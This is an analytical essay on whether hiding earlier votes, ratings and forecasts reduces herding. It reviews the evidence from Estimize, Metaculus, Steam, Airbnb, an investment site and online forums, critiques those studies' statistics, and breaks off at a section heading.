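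Some people who created polls on Twitter (now X) added an answer such as "show me the results" for users who only wanted to see the outcome. The blog post on Twitter polls proposed making it a standard feature. Readers must then recalculate the shares. If the options have 42, 28 and 30 per cent and the last is "show me the results", the true split is 60 to 40. A site can avoid this with a button that reveals the results and bars the user from voting afterwards. This lets people look without voting, which those with no opinion reasonably want, but it loses the votes of people who look first and would have voted later. Requiring a written comment with every vote also deters throwaway votes, but it deters many genuine ones too.

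Users can get around hidden votes by looking with one account and voting with another. When someone on Hacker News suggested showing scores to a random half of users, another person asked what would stop people from opening new accounts until they got one that could see the scores. The suggested remedy was to exclude recent accounts and those with few points, but this also shuts out honest newcomers. Sites can instead discard suspicious votes without announcing it. Hacker News says that its anti-abuse software drops some votes, and Glenski and Weninger report that Reddit blurred the totals of up-votes and down-votes to combat spam. Outsiders then can't check the count. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) found that Twitter displayed different vote counts to the public and to the people who had created the polls, possibly because it had filtered out votes that looked automated. NIH doesn't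 have the problem of second accounts because it knows who its reviewers are.

Users may also find the score somewhere else. The HNPoints add-on relied on a shared database, to which users could add the scores they could see. A site could stop this by hiding users' own scores from them, but that would remove the only feedback newcomers still get. It cannot hide a rival site's ratings of the same beer. Hiding scores until voting closes prevents leaks from the site itself, but only works where voting has an end.

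Sorting a list by score reveals part of what the hidden vote counts would have shown, and an item's position also affects whether people read it. Hacker News ranks comments mainly by points and age, but also by users' flags and moderators' decisions, so a high position is a rough sign of approval. A random order would remove this signal. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings, but it also showed people a lot of uninteresting material, which may drive them away. A site could instead show a random order to a small share of visitors and use only those visitors' votes to rank the list for everyone else. They would still see a worse page, and the ranking would rest on far fewer votes.

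## What happened when forecasts were hidden

The most direct evidence on hiding forecasts comes from Estimize, a site where anyone can forecast a company's earnings per share for a coming quarter. Leigh Drogen, a former hedge fund manager, founded it in 2011 as an alternative to the Wall Street consensus, the average forecast of professional analysts at banks and brokerages. Estimize let two researchers, Da and Huang, hide forecasts from randomly chosen users, and each company's earnings later showed whose forecasts had been closest. About a third of the 2,516 users they studied worked in finance, and a fifth were students.

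Before the change, a user who opened a company's page saw its earnings for the past eight quarters, the Wall Street consensus, the Estimize consensus and a list of every user's forecast. Users gained points for being more accurate than Wall Street and lost points for being less accurate, with much larger gains and losses for bold forecasts. The site kept the exact formula secret, so users could not easily calculate how closely to copy others to earn the most points.

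### Who looked before forecasting

Da and Huang began with the site's records from March 2012 to March 2015, using 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings releases by 730 companies, with at least ten forecasts for each release. They could also tell from page-view records how long each user had spent on the company's page before forecasting. In the average release, 36 per cent of forecasts came from users who had spent more than five seconds there.

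The researchers first estimated how heavily users relied on their own information. If a user relies on it too heavily, her forecasts will tend to be too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it. Users who had not looked at the page overshot by 0.42 cents for every cent between their forecast and the consensus, while users who had looked overshot by 0.15 cents. In the researchers' model, this overshoot equals 1 − h/k, where k is the weight a user gives to her own information and h is the weight that would make her forecast most accurate. Users who had not looked therefore gave their own information about 1.7 times the ideal weight, and users who had looked gave it about 1.2 times.

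Looking at the page made people herd, but it also brought them closer to the weight that gave them the most accurate individual forecasts. Among forecasts of the same release, those made after viewing the page were about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings, or 0.3 cents closer after controlling for differences between individuals.

Da and Huang estimate that the consensus error was 3.8 cents larger when everyone had looked at the page showing other users' forecasts than when nobody had. The median error was only three cents. Users may look more often when a company is hard to predict, which would exaggerate the estimated harm. When the researchers measured Estimize's error relative to Wall Street's error on the same release, the difference fell to about 0.8 cents.

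They also split the forecasts for each release by whether the user had first looked at other people's forecasts, and compared the averages of the two groups. The average of the group that had not looked was closer to the actual figure in 59 per cent of 2,127 releases, but that group was also usually larger. An average release had 20 forecasts, about 13 from users who had not looked and seven from users who had. If all 20 errors were independent and followed the same bell curve, the average of 13 forecasts would be closer than the average of seven about 60 per cent of the time, even if looking did no harm. Group size probably explains only part of the result, because shared errors would make it less of an advantage, but the comparison is still weaker evidence that looking does harm than it appears.

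The other comparisons fit the diversity prediction theorem. Users who had looked at the page had the smaller average squared error in 54 per cent of releases, but users who had not looked made more diverse forecasts in 59 per cent. When more of the forecasters in the final days had looked at the page, the consensus was also more likely to err in the same direction at the end as at the start.

The problem with all these comparisons is that users decided for themselves whether to look. Someone with little information of her own may be more likely to check what others think, and her forecast would add little to the consensus whether or not she looked. Da and Huang therefore needed to choose at random who could look.

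### The experiment of 2015

During the second and third quarters of 2015, Estimize randomly selected companies, then randomly selected some of the users who visited those companies' pages. These users saw a page without the Estimize consensus or anyone's forecasts for the current quarter, and a pop-up message explained the experiment. As soon as a user submitted a forecast, the site restored the full page, and the user could revise. The other users saw the full page from the start.

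Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest in time by a different user who could see everything, and dropped pairs made more than 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 releases with at least 15 pairs, 13 from a pilot and 90 from a second round. The two groups were similar. Professionals made up 27 per cent of each, and average errors on earlier forecasts were 11.1 cents for the blind group and 11.5 cents for the group that could see everything.

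Individual blind forecasts were less accurate, by about 0.2 cents on average, but they varied more. The standard deviation of forecasts by users who saw the full page was 11 per cent lower. In 62 of the 103 releases, the mean of the blind forecasts was closer to actual earnings than the mean of the other forecasts.

Da and Huang report that a result like this would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. That is far too strong for a simple count of wins, since a fair coin comes up heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2 per cent of the time. The data are compatible with blind means winning anywhere from 51 to 70 per cent of the time. That range may be too narrow, because the same people forecast many companies over the same few months, so the 103 results are not fully independent.

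The researchers also tested each release by recalculating both means repeatedly, leaving out a different user each time. They counted a win as significant if the same side won more than nine out of ten recalculations. By this standard the blind mean won 58 times and the other mean 38 times. A significant win did not depend on a single person, but a new group of users might still produce a different winner. The test also seems easy to pass, since 96 of the 103 releases had a significant winner.

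The blind users could still see the Wall Street consensus on their page. Da and Huang regard this as an advantage, since a user who knew nothing about a company could fall back on a sensible figure. But the experiment therefore compared users who saw only the Wall Street consensus with users who also saw other users' forecasts, and any mistake in the consensus could spread to both groups. Hiding forecasts on a site with no such outside figure might lead to more wild guesses, and perhaps also to a larger gain in independence.

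Among users who reached a company's page, those who saw the blind version were more likely to submit a forecast. They may have wanted to see the rest of the page, or the pop-up message may have encouraged them. Some may have entered a careless figure to unlock the page, but the blind mean was still more often the more accurate one.

### Blind forecasts against revised ones

The experiment also produced two forecasts from the same person, one before seeing other people's forecasts and one after. Da and Huang compared these only in the pilot, where half of the blind users revised within ten minutes. In the second round, revisions came two days later on average, and news about the company might have come out by then.

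On average, the revisions moved forecasts a little over halfway to the consensus on the page. Individual forecasts were more accurate after revision in ten of the 13 releases. But the mean of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual result in ten releases, the mean of the revised forecasts was closer in two, and they tied in one. The table shows how many cents each mean missed by.

| Company | Blind users | Error of blind mean | Error of revised mean | Advantage of blind mean |
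|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 17 | 166.82 | 168.12 | 1.30 |
| Ford | 24 | 3.42 | 3.92 | 0.50 |
| Bank of America | 16 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 0.43 |
| Exxon Mobil | 19 | 31.95 | 32.32 | 0.37 |
| FireEye | 16 | 3.44 | 3.69 | 0.25 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 17 | 3.18 | 3.29 | 0.11 |
| Whole Foods | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Facebook | 91 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 0.09 |
| Under Armour | 40 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
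| Apple | 133 | 7.44 | 7.45 | 0.01 |
| Alcoa | 22 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Chipotle | 35 | 21.14 | 20.86 | −0.28 |
| Gilead Sciences | 58 | 53.41 | 50.47 | −2.94 |

A fair coin would give ten or more wins in 12 decided cases about 2 per cent of the time, so the blind means probably didn't win more often by luck. But their ten wins add up to 3.19 cents and their two losses to 3.22 cents, so they were no more accurate in total. This sum gives most weight to companies with large errors, and the blind means look better in proportional terms. They reduced the error by about 13 per cent for Ford and 14 per cent for Bank of America, while revision reduced Gilead's by less than 6 per cent. For Apple, though, forecasting blind improved the consensus of 133 users by only a hundredth of a cent.

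People moved a long way towards the consensus, but the margins were small because that consensus came from people much like themselves and was probably close to their own average. This suggests that a site with a similar crowd can let people revise their forecasts without much harm to the mean, as long as they form a first opinion before seeing other people's forecasts.

### Influential users

Da and Huang suspected that some users had more influence than others. They used the site's records of who had opened whose list of forecasts to score each user with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. With this method, a view counts for more if it comes from a user who is often viewed. They classed the top fifth of users as influential. Three other measures, including how often a user forecast and how often later forecasts moved towards that user's figure, gave similar results.

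People followed influential users more closely than they followed other users. For every cent between a forecast and the consensus, looking at the page reduced the typical overshoot by 0.21 cents when few influential users had forecast the release and by 0.34 cents when many had. The consensus tended to rise in the last days before the announcement if influential users had forecast above it early on, and to fall if they had forecast below it.

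The researchers used share prices to identify early forecasts that were likely to be wrong. If a company's shares fell on the day that an influential user raised the consensus, the optimism was probably misplaced, and the final consensus became less accurate. If the shares fell and influential users forecast below the consensus, the final consensus became more accurate. On days when the shares rose, the researchers found no clear effect on accuracy in either direction. The effects they found were a few tenths of a cent, and the model explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how much the consensus improved.

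Whether following these users is a mistake depends partly on whether they know more than others. Da and Huang contradict themselves on this, writing in their introduction that influential users are not more accurate, but later that they issue more accurate forecasts on average. Following them could do harm in either case, because even a very good forecaster makes some mistakes, and if many people copy her, fewer people are left to offset them.

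### After Estimize hid everyone's forecasts

Since November 2015, Estimize has hidden other users' forecasts from each user until they submit their own. WashU reports that Estimize staff called the blind data "unequivocally better" on the company's blog, but a 62 to 41 result is not strong enough to support that claim. To check whether the consensus had improved, Da and Huang then compared results for 1,641 companies before March 2015 with results from November 2015 onwards, matched by quarter of the year. The later period ends in October 2016 according to the text of their paper, but in February 2016 according to the note under the table.

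The Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 56.67 per cent of the time before forecasts were hidden and 64.11 per cent of the time afterwards. The gain was larger for companies with few forecasts.

| Number of forecasts | Companies | Beat Wall Street before | Beat Wall Street after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,641 | 56.67% | 64.11% | 7.44 |
| Up to 10 | 660 | 54.85% | 64.24% | 9.39 |
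| 11 to 30 | 315 | 56.51% | 64.44% | 7.93 |
| More than 30 | 210 | 62.38% | 66.67% | 4.29 |

This pattern fits the idea that hiding forecasts mainly removes the extra weight of early ones, which fades as a crowd grows. But the reported statistics overstate how certain the gains are. The test statistic for all companies, 6.28, comes from treating the earlier success rate as exactly known. If each company counts once in each period, allowing for chance in both rates lowers it to about 4.4, so the overall gain is still very unlikely to be luck. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the same correction lowers the statistic from 1.32 to about 0.9, so that gain could easily be chance.

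A larger problem is that Estimize changed the rule for everybody at once, so anything else that changed in the same period could have caused the improvement. The site might have attracted better forecasters, or Wall Street's analysts might have become less accurate. Comparing companies with similar numbers of forecasts rules out growth in the crowd as the cause, but not a change in who was forecasting or when they made their forecasts.

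*The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts*, a separate study, found that Estimize beat Wall Street 60 per cent of the time 30 days before an announcement and 64 per cent of the time the day before, according to the University of Kentucky. If users began to submit or update their forecasts later in the quarter, the success rate could rise by several points even if their forecasts were no more independent.

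Other estimates from before the change were also higher than Da and Huang's 57 per cent. Da and Huang cite a 2015 working paper by Adebambo and Bliss that put the figure between 58 and 64 per cent, and Drogen claimed about 67 per cent in IR Impact's *Estimize offers new approach to consensus estimates* (2013). These figures cover different companies and dates, so they do not disprove an improvement. But 64 per cent was not unprecedented for the site, and the gain is convincing only if the same method measured the same thing in both periods.

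Mendoza College of Business, Da's school at the University of Notre Dame, announced that the forecasts had "greatly increased in accuracy". The comparison with Wall Street cannot show a large improvement, because it counts a win by a hundredth of a cent the same as a win by a dollar. The randomised experiment is better evidence that hiding the forecasts improved accuracy. The pilot is the best guide to the size of the improvement, which seems to have been small for large, heavily followed companies.

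Estimize also publishes its consensus on Bloomberg terminals, the data screens that many financial professionals use. A professional with access to one could have looked up the consensus there before forecasting on the site. If any did, hiding it would look less effective than if nobody could see it elsewhere.

### Metaculus's hidden period

Metaculus, a site where people estimate the probability of future events, initially hides its consensus forecast on each new question from everyone, including users who have already made a forecast. This consensus, called the Community Prediction, is a median of users' latest forecasts that gives more weight to newer ones. Metaculus says it hides the figure to avoid giving "inordinate weight to the very first predictions", which might bias later ones. The hidden period usually lasts two to three days, but it can last for weeks in tournaments.

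The site's second reason is that someone can score well by copying the Community Prediction, which is better than most individual forecasters, without thinking about the question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two kinds of score that reward this. One is the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a coin toss. If the Community Prediction is 80 per cent and events like this happen 80 per cent of the time, a copier gains 68 points when the event happens and loses 132 when it does not, for an average gain of 28 points.

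A forecaster can earn a positive Peer score, which compares her with everyone else on the question, by copying the median forecast. Suppose four people put the probability of an event at 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and a fifth copies their median of 75. Her Peer score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the others gave it, multiplied by 100. She gets about 1 point if the event happens and about 12 if it does not. She gains either way because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily and she has avoided both extremes.

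An older score at Metaculus, the Relative score, removed the advantage of copying by comparing each forecast with the median, so someone who copied the median would have scored zero. But the median was so hard to beat that most forecasters had negative scores. Metaculus replaced the score partly because many people found this demoralising and took part less. The new score makes people happier to compete, but it rewards copying, which the hidden period is supposed to prevent.

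Hiding the consensus for three days cannot prevent copying if users can wait until it is revealed. Metaculus therefore sometimes gives the hidden period extra weight in coverage, the proportion of a question's life during which a user has an active forecast. If the hidden period counts for half of the coverage, a user who first forecasts after it ends can get at most 50 per cent. When a user asked whether copying would bring endless Baseline points, a staff member replied that it would score well, and that hidden periods lessened the problem somewhat.

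Metaculus has also considered a leaderboard that would score only each user's last forecast before the consensus appeared. This would reward judgement without requiring people to follow the news every day. The site now calculates "spot" scores, which by default use the forecast in place when the consensus is revealed. These reward blind forecasts, and users can still revise their forecasts later.

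One forecaster defended copying, arguing that knowing when other people's opinions are more reliable than one's own is an important skill, and that a site can measure it only if users are free to defer. On this view, Metaculus should stop giving credit for agreeing with the consensus but still let people use the consensus. That would stop the site from unfairly rewarding copiers, but copied forecasts would still enter the consensus and make it look as though more people had thought about the question.

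The setting that hides the Community Prediction was once available only to users who had reached a certain level or spent points on it. One user who wanted it to be the default said it would help him avoid anchoring.

Users who forecast after the hidden period can see the consensus, and forecasts made during it soon expire. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's life unless the user updates or confirms it. On a question that is open for 100 days, a forecast made during the first three days lapses by the thirteenth. To keep it active, the user has to come back when the consensus is visible, so late in a question's life almost every forecast in the median comes from someone who could have seen the median first.

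### Signs of copying on Metaculus

An analysis posted on an online forum looked for herding in 626 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. It used the first quarter of each question's life, to reduce the effect of news. If later forecasters copied the median, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of forecasts) should have narrowed as more people joined, but it barely changed, averaging 22 percentage points with four forecasters and 21 with 32. The consensus also kept moving, by an average of 9 points as the crowd grew from four to eight people and 7 points as it grew from 16 to 32.

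This result does not rule out a constant amount of herding, which would not make the range narrower over time. In the running-mean model, every voter after the first moves the same proportion of the way towards the score, so the range is too narrow from the second vote onwards. The analysis allows for this, concluding only that herding did not seem to increase with the number of forecasters.

The most common formula for quartiles also gives small groups a narrower interquartile range. Two independent forecasts drawn from a bell curve have an expected range less than half that of 32. If the figures for Metaculus come from that formula, a constant range as the group grew would suggest that forecasts were becoming more alike. A commenter on the analysis also found that people chose exactly the median unusually often, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five. This would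 happen if a minority copied the median and the rest forecast independently.

None of this evidence measures whether hiding the Community Prediction makes it more accurate. Metaculus could test this by randomly assigning questions a hidden period of three days or three weeks, then comparing the accuracy of the consensus at the same time after each question opens. It already uses hidden periods of different lengths, but the longer ones are in tournaments, which have prizes and may attract different people.

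### Tests since 2025

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether the mistakes of AI language models were spreading into the Community Prediction, as they might if forecasters consulted the models. A hidden period cannot prevent this, since forecasters can still ask a model while the consensus is invisible. The consensus tended to shift towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but both were moving towards the truth as evidence arrived. After allowing for that, the researchers found no remaining link. However, they calculated that their test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, so the result is weak evidence on whether forecasters are copying from AI. Copying by a small number of users would also not show up in a median.

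*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used AI models as the forecasters. The models forecast independently and then again after deliberating with one another, much as blind users of Estimize could revise their forecasts after the reveal. The researchers measured accuracy by log loss, where lower is better.

| Group | Information | Independent forecasts | After deliberation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
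| Different models | Shared by all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided between them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical models | Shared by all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Identical models | Divided between them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved slightly, while groups of identical models did not. That makes sense if forecasters gain from an exchange only when they bring different approaches to it. But only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and if deliberation had no effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would still produce a p-value that low about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected the groups with divided information to gain most, since their members had facts to share, but those groups did not. The information had not significantly improved the models' independent forecasts either, so the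 groups may have had little worth sharing.

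## What happened when ratings and scores were hidden

Among studies of ratings, the closest equivalent to the Estimize study comes from a website where investment professionals post recommendations and rate one another's. The site showed a recommendation's average rating only after four people had rated it, so the fifth rater was the first to see the average. Botelho (2024), in *From Audience to Evaluator*, used this rule to measure how seeing the average affected later ratings. Most users worked for hedge funds or mutual funds, according to *We Follow The Herd When Ratings Are Used*, a summary of the study. Users gave each recommendation two scores from 1 to 5, one for the quality of the analysis and one for the return they expected.

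### Four hidden ratings

On Estimize before 2015, people with little information of their own may have been the most likely to look at other forecasts. On the investment site, users could not choose whether to see the average, because that depended only on how many people had already rated the recommendation. The fourth and fifth raters probably differed little except in when they arrived. The *Online Appendix for From Audience to Evaluator* also compares recommendations with and without a visible average and finds them similar on the characteristics it lists.

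The rule did not hide averages at random. A recommendation's average appeared only after four people had rated it, by which time the recommendation was older and its keenest readers may already have rated it. But ratings changed as soon as the average appeared, whereas ageing or a shift in the audience would probably have changed them gradually.

Ten per cent of viewers rated a recommendation while the average was hidden, and 4 per cent did once it was visible. Botelho describes this as a fall of about half, which is consistent with the percentages being rounded. Those who rated also gave scores 54 to 63 per cent closer to the average. If ratings had typically been one star away from it, they would now be about 0.4 stars away.

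Some of this narrowing would happen even if earlier ratings had no influence on later ones, because an average of four ratings varies less than an average of one or two. If ratings were independent and followed the same bell curve, the fifth would typically fall about 12 per cent closer to the average of the ratings before it than the second, third and fourth did. That is far less than the narrowing Botelho found.

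In the running-mean model, a drop of this size corresponds to a pull of about 0.6. If four people rate blind and everyone after them has that pull, the first four ratings account for 54 per cent of the average after 20 votes, compared with 20 per cent if everyone rated blind.

Botelho considered three reasons for the copying. Concern for reputation was unlikely because users were anonymous. Botelho looked for competition between rivals by comparing people in junior and senior positions. Botelho looked for deference by measuring how far each rating departed from that person's usual rating, and by separating specialists, who had previously posted a recommendation in the same industry, from everyone else. Only specialists resisted the visible average, and Botelho concludes that most of the others deferred to colleagues they assumed knew better.

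Anchoring might produce the same pattern, since a number on the screen should have the least effect on someone who already has a firm opinion. In the study of board gamers by Sunder and colleagues, experienced raters gave less weight to the crowd but still followed their friends.

The hidden ratings had no detectable relationship with the stocks' long-run performance, so later raters were moving towards an average that, as far as anyone could tell, did not help predict returns. Hiding the average for longer would have kept their ratings independent, but nothing in the study suggests that this would have led to better stock picks. However, stock prices are so erratic that a small amount of skill among four raters would be hard to detect. The scores for analysis may also have been a fair guide to how well people had argued their case.

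### Steam's review box

Steam, the main online shop for PC games, accidentally stopped showing reviewers a game's average rating. Players either recommend a game or don't, and the shop displays the percentage who do. Until October 2019, players had to return to the game's shop page, which showed this percentage, to write a review. An update then let them write the whole review in a box that appeared when they closed a game after a few hours of play. The company apparently wanted more reviews.

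*Social Influence in Online Reviews* (Di Lizia, 2024) compared 6.4 million reviews of 249 popular games from before and after the update, using only people who wrote reviews in both periods. Before the update, a player was 5.4 percentage points more likely to recommend a game whose displayed rating was ten points higher. Afterwards, the difference was 2.8 percentage points.

The remaining 2.8 points may not be due to influence. If developers ruin a game with a bad patch, for instance, the average falls and the next reviewer thinks less of the game, whether or not they have seen the average. Before allowing for differences between games and players, a ten-point higher average went with a nine-point higher chance of a recommendation. Di Lizia attributes about 30 per cent of that link to influence, so treating all of it as herding would overestimate the effect roughly threefold.

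Low-rated games gained most from the update. Di Lizia estimates that the chance of a positive review rose by about 13 percentage points for a game with a 50 per cent rating and by about two points for a game with 90 per cent. Seeing a low average had made players more negative, but seeing a high one had not made them more positive. This is the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found on their news site, where readers followed false up-votes and offset false down-votes. Perhaps readers thought a single down-vote on a reasonable comment was unfair, whereas players took a low percentage from thousands of others as evidence.

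The box both hid the average and asked for a review from people who would never have gone back to the shop to write one, which weakens the evidence that seeing the average influences ratings. Before the update, reviews of a poor game may have come mainly from players annoyed enough to return to the shop. The box would then have brought in contented players, and the ratings of low-rated games would have risen even if the average had never influenced anyone. Di Lizia controls for price, the number of players and time played, and argues that selection does not explain the result. Following the same people doesn't fully rule out selection, because the same person may review different games when a box appears.

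Two other findings still suggest that other people's ratings influenced users. After the update, the wording of reviews also depended less on the average. The effect came mainly from less experienced users, much as non-specialists did most of the copying on the investment site.

Some influence probably remained after the update, because many players will have read a game's rating before they bought it.

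### Extreme opinions and moderate ones

Comparisons between different sites are weaker evidence. *How Public Opinion Forms* (Wu and Huberman, 2008) compared a site that showed earlier ratings with one that hid them until the user had voted. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, ratings on the site that hid them followed a regular pattern, while opinion on the site that showed them ended up either neutral or strongly on one side, with new votes reinforcing old ones and becoming more extreme. But the sites had different users rating different things, and either difference could explain the contrast.

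*Opinion formation under costly expression* (2010) found almost the opposite in large collections of online reviews. Later opinions differed from earlier ones and made the average less extreme. People were more likely to disagree with others when giving an opinion took effort.

Effort may explain why the two results differ. Someone who agrees with 200 glowing reviews gains little by writing another, while someone who had a bad experience has a reason to spend ten minutes saying so. If voting takes one click, people who agree will vote too. Showing earlier votes can therefore distort a site's average by changing both how people vote and who votes, and these effects may push the average in opposite directions. They did not on the investment site, where fewer people rated once they could see the average, and those who did gave ratings closer to it.

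### Voting before and after the reveal

The California Report Card, a website designed to encourage political engagement, showed users the aggregate rating for an issue only after they had rated it themselves, and then let them change their rating. In 9,390 ratings, the researchers found that users moved towards the aggregate more than chance would explain.

The researchers fitted a curve to the pairs of ratings, one given blind and one given after seeing the score, and used it to estimate what people would have said blind. This removed 76 per cent of the bias. A site might use the same method to correct ratings it had already collected from people who could see the score, provided it first gathered some blind votes to fit the curve.

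A correction of this kind would probably be too small. People who have already committed to a rating may not bother to change it, or may not like to, so revisions are likely to understate how much the same figure would influence someone who saw it before rating. Estimize's users moved about halfway to the consensus when they revised, but they were trying to get a financial forecast right. The method also treats every change of mind as a bias. A user who gave a public service the lowest mark after one bad morning, then raised it on learning that most people were satisfied, may have had a good reason to do so.

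### Airbnb's simultaneous reviews

On Airbnb, where travellers rent homes from private hosts, guest and host review each other. When the site published each review at once, a guest who complained about a dirty kitchen could expect a bad review in return, and someone who posted a flattering review first might hope for a flattering one back. To address this, Airbnb ran an experiment comparing immediate publication with a rule that neither side could see the other's review until both had written one or a fixed time had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) report the results in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*.

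*Tit for Tat* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that hiding reviews increased their number by about 2 per cent among guests and 10 per cent among hosts. Reviews with negative text became 12 per cent more common among guests and 17 per cent more common among hosts, which suggests that people had been holding back criticism. One-star ratings of hosts fell by 31 per cent, because guests could no longer retaliate against a lukewarm review. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 per cent, or about a hundredth of a star.

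These changes provide little evidence about herding. A guest who retaliates is reacting to the host's review of them, not copying an earlier rating of the flat. Guests in both groups could still see previous guests' ratings of the flat, so any influence from those ratings would have affected both groups alike. The experiment does show that people write more reviews, and franker ones, when they cannot be punished for them. That matters wherever voters rate each other, as colleagues do in some performance reviews.

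### Tildes and LessWrong

When discussion sites have tried hiding scores, they have mostly done so without a control group. Tildes, a small forum, hid comment vote counts for just over a week, then asked its users for their opinions in a thread called *Comment vote counts are now visible again*.

One user enjoyed the week because other people's votes no longer coloured their opinion of a comment, and popular comments that seemed wrong were less likely to provoke an angry reply. Another found the site lonelier, because without visible counts they couldn't tell whether fifteen people had read a comment or none had. A third missed using the counts to judge whether their own comments were any good. Several people suggested showing users the votes on their own comments only, as Hacker News does.

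The user who had felt lonely proposed capping the displayed count at ten, so that a comment with 43 votes and one with 11 would both show ten. Sorting by the capped count and breaking ties at random would give late comments a better chance of being read. But a cap would leave the first ten votes visible, and those influence later voters most. The investment site did the opposite, hiding only the first few votes.

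People are poor judges of how much votes influence them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little to do with how they voted, although planted votes changed the final scores of Reddit posts. The reaction on Tildes is also hard to interpret, because vote counts were visible again by then. The comment about loneliness received 68 votes and the one in favour of hiding counts received 33, but earlier votes may have influenced later ones.

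Some voters want to see the score so that they can correct it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment*, one user suggested hiding scores for an hour after a comment appears, so that one early vote could not set off a run of others. Another objected that they often used strong votes to rescue comments that had been voted down for no good reason. Few of these comments deserved a strong vote on their merits, so without the score the user could not tell which ones needed it. Hiding scores prevents these corrections. Fewer should be needed, since fewer people will pile on after the first down-vote, but a hostile group that arrives early can still do damage that nobody else will notice.

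### Why more people vote

In all three of the larger studies, more people voted when the site hid other votes.

| Site | What the site hid | Number of votes | What the votes were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment site | The average, until there were four ratings | 10% of viewers rated, against 4% who could see the average | More varied |
| Steam | The average, from people using the review box | Daily reviews tripled | More positive, mainly for low-rated games |
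| Airbnb | The other party's review, until both had written | Up 2% among guests and 10% among hosts | Slightly lower average, more criticism, fewer one-star ratings of hosts |

Participation rose for different reasons. Holtz and Fradkin attribute the rise in reviews on Airbnb to curiosity, since writing a review was the quickest way to read the other party's. Estimize's blind users also forecast more often, and they too could unlock a page by doing so. Steam's review box let players write a review without going to the shop, and that convenience probably explains most of the increase on Steam.

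Curiosity cannot explain the result on the investment site, because rating a recommendation there did not reveal its score. More likely, people who see an average feel that no more ratings are needed, or that they have nothing to add to what better-informed colleagues have said. The site's rule is attractive because it gave nobody a reason to enter a careless rating just to see the score, as people do in polls that show results only after a vote.

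Showing the average can reduce accuracy more by discouraging people from rating than by influencing the ratings they give. Suppose 200 people view a recommendation, and 10 per cent of them rate it while the average is hidden but only 4 per cent do so once it is shown. A site that never showed the average would collect 20 ratings. Under the four-rating rule, the first four would come from the first 40 viewers and about six more from the other 160, for a total of ten. If one person's rating is typically off by a star and the errors are independent, the average of 20 ratings is typically off by 0.22 stars and the average of ten by 0.32. If the last six raters also move 0.6 of the way towards the displayed average, the error rises to 0.37. About two thirds of the increase from 0.22 to 0.37 therefore comes from having fewer ratings.

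This calculation assumes that later viewers would have been as willing to rate as the early ones. It also counts every rating as equally thoughtful, although Tausczik and Cupani found that contributions that took effort were rarer on Reddit forums that hid scores.

Hiding ratings and scores has no similarly consistent effect on the average. The average rose on Steam, where a low score had been lowering users' opinions, and fell on Airbnb, where fear of retaliation had been discouraging criticism. Whether another site's average would rise or fall depends on what its users were reacting to.

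### Judging a rule without a true answer

None of these studies could compare ratings with the correct ones, except in Botelho's analysis of stock returns. The usual substitute for a correct rating is the average of blind votes, but using it cannot show that blind voting is better because it already assumes that.

Repeating the vote with separate crowds, as Salganik and colleagues did in their music markets, avoids that assumption, because large differences between the crowds' results point to chance. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues found in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* that a market can display popularity and stay predictable. But predictable results can still be wrong, because separate crowds can make the same mistake.

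A more useful test is whether a score helps the people who rely on it. A restaurant site could show the running score to a random half of its reviewers and hide it from the rest. Suppose the reviewers who saw the score give restaurant A 4.6 stars and restaurant B 4.3, while the blind reviewers give A 4.0 and B 4.3. The site could then randomly send willing customers to A or B and see which group was happier. It should measure happiness by return visits and refund requests as well as by another blind rating, because blind ratings will naturally predict other blind ratings best.

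Better reviews should reduce adverse selection, in which poor hosts and guests do well because nobody can tell them from good ones. Fradkin and colleagues at Airbnb looked for this effect when reviews were simultaneous and found none, even with large samples.

In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had not yet written a review. The offer raised the review rate by 70 per cent and cut the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points, so the ratings looked more complete and more honest. Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market* reports that guests and hosts nevertheless ended up less well matched, probably because the extra reviews had less to do with the quality of the homes. It argues that the number and tone of reviews are not enough to judge a change in a rating system. The same applies to a rule that hides ratings until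 a user has voted, even if it brings in more votes and a wider spread of them.

The lack of a market benefit from simultaneous reviews is weaker evidence against hiding other customers' scores. The rule changed Airbnb's average rating by a hundredth of a star, which would lead few travellers to choose a different flat. On Steam, the review box changed the outlook for a badly rated game by many percentage points, and Di Lizia estimates that buyers value one extra percentage point of approval as much as a $2.50 price cut. A randomised test on a site like Steam would be more likely to show whether hiding scores leads people to games they enjoy more.

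## When seeing other people's answers helps

Steam and Airbnb cannot check whether a rating is right, but experimenters can check answers to factual questions. Several have tested whether people give better answers after seeing one another's. Much of the apparent conflict between their results disappears once we separate the accuracy of each person's answer from the accuracy of the aggregate.

### More alike and more confident

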